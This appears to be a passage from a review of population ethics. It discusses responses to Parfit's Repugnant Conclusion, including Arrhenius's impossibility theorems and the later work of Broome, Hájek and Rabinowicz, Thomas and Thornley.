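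Arrhenius also describes a version in which even the peak stays the same. Suppose everyone in both worlds has the same good things, worth 110 levels. In Raised A Plus, pain and suffering lower the first 1,000 people by 9 levels and the other billion by 15, which leaves them at 101 and 95. In B, they lower everyone by 11 levels, to 99. Moving to B leaves the best things in everyone's life intact, reduces total suffering by more than a quarter and spreads the rest equally. It is very hard to find any value by which B is worse, except that 1,000 people suffer slightly more.

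Parfit could object that this changes his example, since he stipulates that people with more welfare also have lives of higher quality. But the Repugnant Conclusion is about welfare levels, and people can reach the same level in many ways. If any enormous population of lives barely worth living is better than A, the conclusion is true of A. Parfit therefore has to block every version of the sequence, including those in which quality never changes.

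### Roller-Coaster Z and Drab Z

A defender might allow this for the first few rounds but deny that it can continue, because the best things must be lost at some point between an excellent life and one barely worth living. Arrhenius disagrees, because welfare here means the welfare of a whole life. Someone could have sixty splendid years, with all the best things in life, followed by twenty years of horrible suffering, and that life could be barely worth living. In the numbers above, the good things would still add 110 levels, and the bad things would subtract 108.

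Parfit knew of this possibility, which he calls Roller-Coaster Z. The good things in people's lives there are as good as those in world A, but so much else is very bad that the lives are barely worth living. He says that this case raises questions he will not discuss, and he concentrates on Drab Z, where nothing is bad and very little is good. To make the case clearer, he imagines the inhabitants of Drab Z as psychologically much simpler than us and compares their pleasures with those of cows munching grass.

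If the best things remain the same throughout the sequence, a conflict between quality and quantity cannot stop it. Imprecision in comparing great joys with great agonies need not block the equalizing steps either, because each of them can reduce agony. The steps that add people increase agony, but Parfit accepts the first of these. Rejecting Dominance Addition becomes more tempting further down, where the added lives contain almost as much agony as joy, but that would be a different solution from his.

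Arrhenius rejects the suggestion that Parfit could accept that Roller-Coaster Z is better than A and use imprecision only to avoid the conclusion that Drab Z is better than A. He credits his argument to the philosopher Tim Campbell. Suppose that everyone in Roller-Coaster Z is at level 2, and that Drab Z has the same number of people, all at level 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, Drab Z is better than Roller-Coaster Z. If Roller-Coaster Z is better than A, then Drab Z is better than A too. The argument doesn't use the drab sequence, so imprecision in that sequence doesn't affect it.

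The remaining option is to deny that any drab life barely worth living has higher welfare than a roller-coaster life barely worth living, perhaps because the two are so unlike that their welfare is only imprecisely comparable. Arrhenius answers by starting with a roller-coaster life that is slightly worse than neutral, and so worse than any drab life worth living. He then adds just enough happy days to make the roller-coaster life barely worth living, which takes only a few. He says it could surely still be worse than some drab life. A committed defender can reply that imprecision must begin at some point, and that the happy days take the life from worse to imprecisely equal. This reply is consistent, but it must hold even for the best drab life that counts as barely worth living, and a few days seem too little to make that difference. Arrhenius adds that a complete discussion of Parfit's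 ideas would have to examine Finite Fine-grainedness more closely.

Fanciullo reaches a similar result with short lives. In Parfit's Short-Lived Z, people live only as long as some flowers bloom, but their lives still contain some of the best things in life. Parfit finds this version of the conclusion significantly less repugnant. Fanciullo shortens the lives to a minute of ecstasy, identical in quality to a minute of life in A. The lives then differ only in length, which is precisely measurable, so enough of the short lives would be better than A. Fanciullo then adds a hundred drab years to each short life and scatters the minute of ecstasy among them. The drab years are worth living and replace nothing, so this seems to be an improvement. The resulting population is almost like Drab Z and is better than A.

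This argument is easier to resist than the one from Roller-Coaster Z. Parfit's examples of the best things include deep friendship and bringing up children well, and these take years. Fanciullo gives each one-minute life the memories that go with it, but a person can have memories of raising a child without having raised one. The people in Roller-Coaster Z have sixty years to raise children.

### Non-Elitism

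A defender of imprecision could also object to how Inequality Aversion is used in the Up Down Argument. There, 1,000 people each lose 198 levels so that a billion can gain one level each, which again requires weighing a few great losses against many small gains. Arrhenius therefore shows that the sequence doesn't need Inequality Aversion, by deriving the step to B from Non-Elitism, one of the conditions of his sixth theorem.

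Under this condition, raising enough worse-off people to a level can outweigh one better-off person's slight fall to that level, whoever else exists at levels between the lowest and the highest involved. Suppose a million people are enough when the levels are 101, 99 and 95. In Raised A Plus, we can lower one person from 101 to 99 and raise a million from 95 to 99. After 1,000 such changes, everyone is at 99, and we have reached B through a series of improvements. If a million people are not enough, we can add more at the start, since Dominance Addition sets no limit on the number. If a fall of two levels is not slight, Finite Fine-grainedness lets us divide it into smaller falls.

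In each of these changes, everyone who benefits gains at least as much as the one person loses, so the difficulty of weighing great losses against small gains never arises. A conflict of values could still make the changes imprecise, and here Parfit's second view is stronger than his first. But if the changes affect only how much people suffer, as in the earlier example, there is no such conflict.

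Anyone who rejects Non-Elitism has to say that no number of worse-off people is large enough to guarantee an improvement. Arrhenius doubts that there is any imprecision even when one person gains as much as another loses. If there is some, and it persists however many people gain, it is greedy, as it was in the theories with a range of critical levels.

### Broome's reply of 2025

Broome (2025) argues in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* that Parfit didn't need imprecision to answer the simplest argument, because it is invalid. Parfit's premise is that for any population there is a better one whose members are slightly worse off. This guarantees a sequence of ever larger and better populations with ever lower welfare, but it doesn't guarantee that welfare falls to the level of lives barely worth living. The levels could run 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, always falling but never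 reaching 50. This can happen even if the ranking of populations is complete and precise.

Arrhenius's own derivation does not have this gap, because Quantity covers every slight fall in welfare and Finite Fine-grainedness guarantees that a finite number of slight falls leads to the bottom. Broome grants that these stronger premises yield the conclusion, but he thinks they appeal to us because we confuse two claims. The first is that for each population there is some fall in welfare that greater numbers can make up for, and the second is that there is one size of fall that they can make up for in every population. He argues that these are so easily confused that we cannot trust intuition to support the second rather than the first.

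He also argues that persistent incommensurability contributes nothing to the solution. It can occur only if there is a limit like the 50 in the example, a welfare level at or below which no population, however large, is better than A. If that limit is above the level of lives barely worth living, the Repugnant Conclusion is already false, whether or not any populations are incommensurable.

Arrhenius and Carlson pointed out to Broome that time, and so perhaps welfare, may come in tiny indivisible units. If so, a falling sequence of levels could not go on forever, and Parfit's argument would be valid. Broome replies that quantum physics could hardly decide a question in ethics. If there are such units, Parfit's premise may fail for populations far larger than any that could exist.

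This is a serious objection to relying on Quantity, but Broome says little about arguments from other premises. A limit at 50 conflicts with the principles behind the Raised A Plus argument. Suppose some population at level 51 is better than A, and we raise everyone in it to 52, add enough people at 48, and equalize at 49. Dominance Addition and Inequality Aversion imply that the result is better than the population at 51, and so better than A, although everyone is now below the supposed limit. Anyone who accepts the limit has to reject one of those principles. Broome's critical-level theory already violates Dominance Addition, because adding enough people below the critical level makes a population worse even if everyone already in it gains.

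## Repairing the strategy: degrees of comparability and work at the Global Priorities Institute

If a plain appeal to imprecision fails, Parfit's followers can refine it, deny some other premise of the theorems, or accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Much of the work on these options comes from Oxford, where several contributors with differing views have worked at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre for philosophers and economists.

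### Almost better

Parfit left a puzzle about the Quantity sequence. People hesitate or disagree when asked whether Einstein or Bach achieved more. If neighbouring populations in the sequence are just as hard to compare, it is odd that so many people judge the larger one better at every step.

In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) answer that incommensurability comes in degrees. On their view, X is better than Y if every permissible preference ordering ranks X above Y, and X and Y are incommensurable if the orderings disagree. If nearly all the orderings rank X above Y, X is "almost better" than Y. People mistake "almost better" for "better" because the two relations are so close, but "almost better" isn't transitive.

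Their recipe works for any number of populations. Suppose there are 100, with welfare levels falling from 100 to 1 and each population far larger than the one before. Suppose also that there are 99 permissible orderings, each with a quality threshold at a different step. The ordering with its threshold between levels 61 and 60, for example, ranks every population above the threshold over every population below it, and otherwise ranks larger populations higher. It therefore ranks the next population lower only at the step from 61 to 60. Since each ordering does this at a different step, 98 of the 99 rank the next population higher at any given step. Yet all 99 rank the first population above the last, because every threshold lies between them.

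| Population | Welfare level | Orderings that rank it above the first population |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 99 | 98 of 99 |
| 3rd | 98 | 97 of 99 |
| 11th | 90 | 89 of 99 |
| 51st | 50 | 49 of 99 |
| 91st | 10 | 9 of 99 |
| 100th | 1 | none |

Hájek and Rabinowicz illustrate such thresholds by imagining populations who spend their lives listening to Bach, Strauss, Kenny G or the local army band. Everyone agrees that music becomes muzak at some point in this sequence and that no increase in population size makes up for the loss, but they disagree about where that point is.

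This is an advance on Parfit because it explains the mistake we are supposed to make. It is also less radical, because incommensurability at two steps can be enough. But it keeps the sharp break that made rejecting Quantity unattractive. Hájek and Rabinowicz show that a complete and transitive ordering must have a threshold to rank the first population above the last, however large the later populations are. So every permissible ordering in their model contains a level at which a slight loss outweighs any gain in numbers. Incomplete preferences could avoid thresholds, but Hájek and Rabinowicz suspect that someone with such preferences would just be undecided between complete preferences that have thresholds.

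Arrhenius and Stefánsson raise a further problem about choice. Plausibly, we ought to choose an option if all permissible orderings except one favour it. Someone who follows this rule through the sequence will end up with the last population, which every ordering ranks below the first.

### The cost of resisting Dominance Addition

Arrhenius and Stefánsson's main reply uses the sequence built from Dominance Addition and Inequality Aversion, as in the Raised A Plus argument. They assume that Hájek and Rabinowicz want incommensurability to be part of the solution. A positive critical level, for instance, would stop the original sequence without any degrees of commensurability, so appealing to such a level would make the new theory redundant.

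If Hájek and Rabinowicz reject Dominance Addition, they have to find a permissible preference for a smaller population over a larger one in which everyone corresponding to the original people is better off and the extra people have lives worth living. The obvious candidate is a preference that gives weight to equality. The weight has to be very great, since we can make both the number of people with better lives and the number of extra people as large as we like.

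The trouble with such a preference shows up in a different comparison. The following numbers fit Arrhenius and Stefánsson's example.

| World | Who lives there |
|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 people at level 50 |
| Unequal | 1,000 people at level 52 and 1,000 at level 90 |
| Equal | 2,000 people at level 51 |

Someone who cares enough about equality may prefer Small to Unequal. Equal, like Small, contains no inequality. Everyone in Equal is better off than anyone in Small, and it has more people with good lives, so this person should rank Equal at least as high as Small. They should therefore prefer Equal to Unequal, even though both have 2,000 people and everyone in Unequal is better off than anyone in Equal.

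If that preference is permissible, Unequal is not better than Equal. This violates a weak version of the Pareto principle, under which one population is better than another of the same size if everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second. It also invites the levelling-down objection, that equality cannot justify making everyone worse off. The exact numbers don't matter. Arrhenius and Stefánsson think some worlds with this structure will cause the problem if inequality is the reason for rejecting Dominance Addition.

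One could try to escape by claiming that populations of different sizes are always incommensurable, so Equal is not at least as good as Small. But then a miserable Stone Age population would be no worse than a huge population living in luxury. Another escape is to base the preference on the value of everyone having a fantastic life, which is a reason to reject some additions but not to prefer Small to Unequal. Arrhenius and Stefánsson find this odd because Hájek and Rabinowicz would have to permit an unfamiliar preference while forbidding one based on equality, which many people value.

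Even then, rejecting Dominance Addition may not give Hájek and Rabinowicz all they want. Suppose we make the members of an excellent population much better off and add a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Inequality Aversion implies that some population in which every life is barely worth living is better than this mixed population on every ordering. So if the mixed population is almost better than the original, the population of barely good lives is too, but they want it to be worse.

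The clash with Pareto is a serious problem, but only for someone who rejects Dominance Addition. The thresholds in Hájek and Rabinowicz's model fit better with rejecting Inequality Aversion. If a threshold lies at level 100, no number of people rising from 95 to 99 can make up for others falling from 101 to 99. Arrhenius and Stefánsson reply that this means giving up Non-Elitism too. One would have to say that a slight loss to one of the best off is only *almost* outweighed, however many of the worst off gain at least as much, and they find this too implausible. Hájek and Rabinowicz could answer that their theory predicts exactly this "almost". That answer is hardest to accept in Arrhenius's earlier example, where the steps change only how much people suffer and nobody loses any of the best things in life.

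### Gaps that close

Persistent gaps cause much of the trouble, so one might look for a theory whose gaps close. In *Population ethics with thresholds*, a paper on the Global Priorities Institute's website, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga propose rankings on which one population must beat another by a certain margin. They use a single critical level and let the margin depend on the difference in population size. With a critical level of 5 and a margin of 5 for each extra person, the ranking is the same as with a range of critical levels from 0 to 10.

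Suppose instead that the margin is a constant 1,000 whenever the sizes differ, and that the critical level is 0. Then 1,000 lives at level 100 are incommensurable with 100,000 lives at level 1, but worse than 101,001 of them, so the Repugnant Conclusion follows. If the critical level is 10, adding 2,101 people at level 9 changes the total by −2,101, while adding ten people in torment at level −100 changes it by −1,100. The difference exceeds the margin, so adding the decent lives is worse than adding the tormented ones. A constant margin makes Parfit's first idea exact, since it ties imprecision to differences in number, but we must still choose between repugnant and sadistic results.

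In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* (2022), Elliott Thornley agrees with Arrhenius that critical-level views cannot avoid certain repugnant and sadistic conclusions. Thornley also objects that on critical-range views, lives with nothing good or bad in them can neutralize the goodness or badness of other lives. Thornley instead places the imprecision within welfare, proposing that the exchange rates between different goods, between different bads, and between goods and bads are imprecise.

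This gives incommensurability the kind of source that Arrhenius could not find in critical-level theories. Whether it blocks the Repugnant Conclusion depends on how imprecise the rates are. If an hour of the best music is worth somewhere between a thousand and a million hours of muzak, two million hours of muzak are better than that hour on every admissible rate. For the two to remain incommensurable however much muzak we add, the rate must have no upper limit, which brings us back to the idea that some goods are lexically better than others.

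### Welfare without small steps

Lexical theories don't need any incommensurability if Finite Fine-grainedness is false. Thomas (2016) sets out such a theory in *Topics in Population Ethics*, an Oxford doctoral thesis written while Thomas belonged to a population ethics project at the Future of Humanity Institute. The relevant chapter shares its title, *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology*, with Thomas's 2018 paper in *Mind*.

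In this theory, each life has an amount of "love" and an amount of "money". Any difference in love outweighs any difference in money, and money breaks ties. The theory ranks populations by the same rule, using their totals. Excellent lives contain some love, and lives barely worth living contain only money. The difference between two lives counts as slight only if they contain the same amount of love.

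Quantity is then true. If everyone loses a little money but keeps the same love, one extra person is enough to make the population better. If nobody has any love, enough extra people make up for the loss of money. Yet no series of slight losses leads from a life with love to one without it, so the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow. Thomas shows that the theory satisfies all the adequacy conditions in Arrhenius's first, fourth, fifth and sixth theorems.

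The second and third theorems use Inequality Aversion, which the lexical theory violates. Thomas replies that the condition has little to do with inequality. Total utilitarianism satisfies it and the lexical theory does not, although both treat an extra unit of welfare as equally valuable whoever receives it.

Thomas is reluctant to rely on denying Finite Fine-grainedness. Suppose that pleasure is all that matters. One life has a hundred years of intense pleasure followed by one neutral minute, and another has one minute of that pleasure followed by a hundred neutral years. Shortening the pleasure a millisecond at a time takes us from the first life to the second in about three trillion steps, each surely slight. Non-hedonists can give a similar example, though Thomas allows that there may be complications.

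### Small steps in risk

Arrhenius and Stefánsson have another reason for rejecting the denial of Finite Fine-grainedness: lotteries can make lives better or worse, and we can make the difference between two lotteries as small as we like by changing the probabilities. In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of finite fine-grainedness)*, Thornley (2021) uses risk to rebuild all six of Arrhenius's theorems without assuming Finite Fine-grainedness. Thornley was then at Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and later worked at the Global Priorities Institute.

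The new theorems are about rankings of prospects, which assign probabilities to populations. In the risky version of Non-Elitism, a large enough gain in welfare for enough worse-off people makes up for a tiny increase in one person's *risk* of falling to the next level in a chosen series. The fall itself could be large, such as the loss of all love or autonomy.

Suppose that raising a million people to the lower of the two levels makes up for adding a thousandth to one person's risk of falling from the higher level. We begin with that person at the higher level and a billion people below both levels. Each step adds a thousandth to the first person's risk and raises another million people to the lower level. After a thousand steps, the first person is certain to fall and the other billion have all reached the lower level. Each outcome is at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity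 the final population is at least as good as the first, despite the gap that Thomas's theory puts between lives with love and lives without it.

The condition only requires *some* fixed increase to be small enough, so it could hold even if, as a defender of lexical views could say, a thousandth is too much. Thornley suggests 10^−100. If a coin landed heads with that probability, and someone had tossed it a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would still be below 10^−73. Anyone who rejects the condition has to say that no number of people gaining could justify even this much extra risk to one person.

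This seems much harder to accept than denying Finite Fine-grainedness. It doesn't refute Thomas's ranking of populations whose existence is certain, but in real choices we are never certain who will exist. Appealing to incomparability doesn't avoid the problem either, because the risky conditions still require one prospect to be at least as good as another.

Thornley is more sympathetic to lexical views in *A dilemma for lexical and Archimedean views in population axiology* (2021). Thornley accepts that lexical views imply either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or that the ranking of populations is radically incomplete. The first option is the sharp break and the second resembles Parfit's solution. But Thornley argues that Archimedean views, on which quantity can always make up for quality, face an analogous dilemma. Total utilitarianism, for example,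 has a similar break at the neutral level, since enough lives just above it are better than any heaven and enough lives just below it are worse than any hell, even if the two kinds of life differ only slightly.

### Vague thresholds

Thomas suggests that vagueness can soften the conflict if welfare does come in small steps. The Quantity sequence resembles the sorites paradox, in which we start with a tall person and conclude that everyone is tall because a millimetre never makes the difference. Nobody accepts that conclusion, so on theories that keep classical logic, one of the steps must be false, though none is definitely false.

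Thomas illustrates this with a simple ranking. A life is sufficient if its welfare reaches a threshold somewhere between 10 and 100, but it is vague where the threshold lies. The population with more sufficient lives is better, and total welfare breaks ties. Lives at level 101 count as sufficient on every sharpening and lives at level 1 on none, so the Repugnant Conclusion is definitely false. The step from 60 to 59 fails only if the threshold lies between those levels, which is true of one ninetieth of the candidates. Each step is therefore almost definitely true, and we can easily mistake it for a truth.

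Broome's vague critical level had to be either repugnant or very sadistic on each sharpening. Thomas's ranking avoids both, because it always counts adding a life worth living as an improvement. But it violates Inequality Aversion outright, and on each sharpening Quantity and Non-Elitism fail somewhere. Thomas denies that this is elitist. Crossing the threshold might matter greatly to the person who crosses it, as Mill thought higher pleasures do. Or it might matter impersonally that more people have enough, in which case we help someone cross because of the threshold, not because they are better off than others.

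As Hájek and Rabinowicz point out, the structure is almost the same as in their model, with sharpenings in place of permissible preferences. Thomas had objected that explanations based on parity are symmetrical, since if two populations are on a par, there is no reason the larger one should *seem* better. Degrees of commensurability resolve that objection, so the choice between the two accounts now depends mostly on whether one thinks there is a fact about which population is better.

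Thomas remains pessimistic about such models, again because of risk. Let A be a world of excellent lives, Z a vast world of lives barely worth living, and Z+ a world like Z with ten times as many people. Most of us would prefer Z+ for certain to a gamble that almost always yields Z and has a minute chance of yielding A. If so, the difference in value between Z and A is limited. Suppose it is less than a million times the difference between Z and Z+. If the value of extra lives never diminishes, a world like Z+ with a trillion times as many people will exceed Z by more than A does, and so will be better than A. Thomas directs this argument at Parfit and says imprecision is no objection, since the argument doesn't require exact values. A defender has to hold that the minute chance of A outweighs the almost certain loss of getting Z instead of Z+.

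### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

In 2021 *Utilitas* published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a statement by Stéphane Zuber and 28 other philosophers and economists. They hold that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that avoiding this conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research. Arrhenius did not sign it, but Stefánsson did, as did Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Christian Tarsney, who were all then at the Global Priorities Institute.

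Signing did not commit anyone to accepting the conclusion. Broome signed, although he defends a critical level above neutral, and so did Susumu Cato, who co-wrote the proposal about margins. Thornley also thinks a theory can be satisfactory even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, despite the title of the paper on risky prospects.

Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion no longer needs to stop the Quantity sequence, but still has to answer Arrhenius's later theorems. The sixth concerns the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which total utilitarianism also implies. A thousand people at level 100 have a total welfare of 100,000. A thousand people in torment at level −100, together with 200,001 people at level 1, have a total of 100,001, so total utilitarianism ranks the second population higher.

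Thomas notes that philosophers disagree about whether the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant, but finds strengthened versions like this one more problematic. One could extend the attitude of the *Utilitas* statement to these versions and say that no single counterintuitive result disqualifies a theory. This reply to Arrhenius would be consistent, but it requires either accepting that enough lives barely worth living can make up for any amount of torment or giving up another of his conditions.
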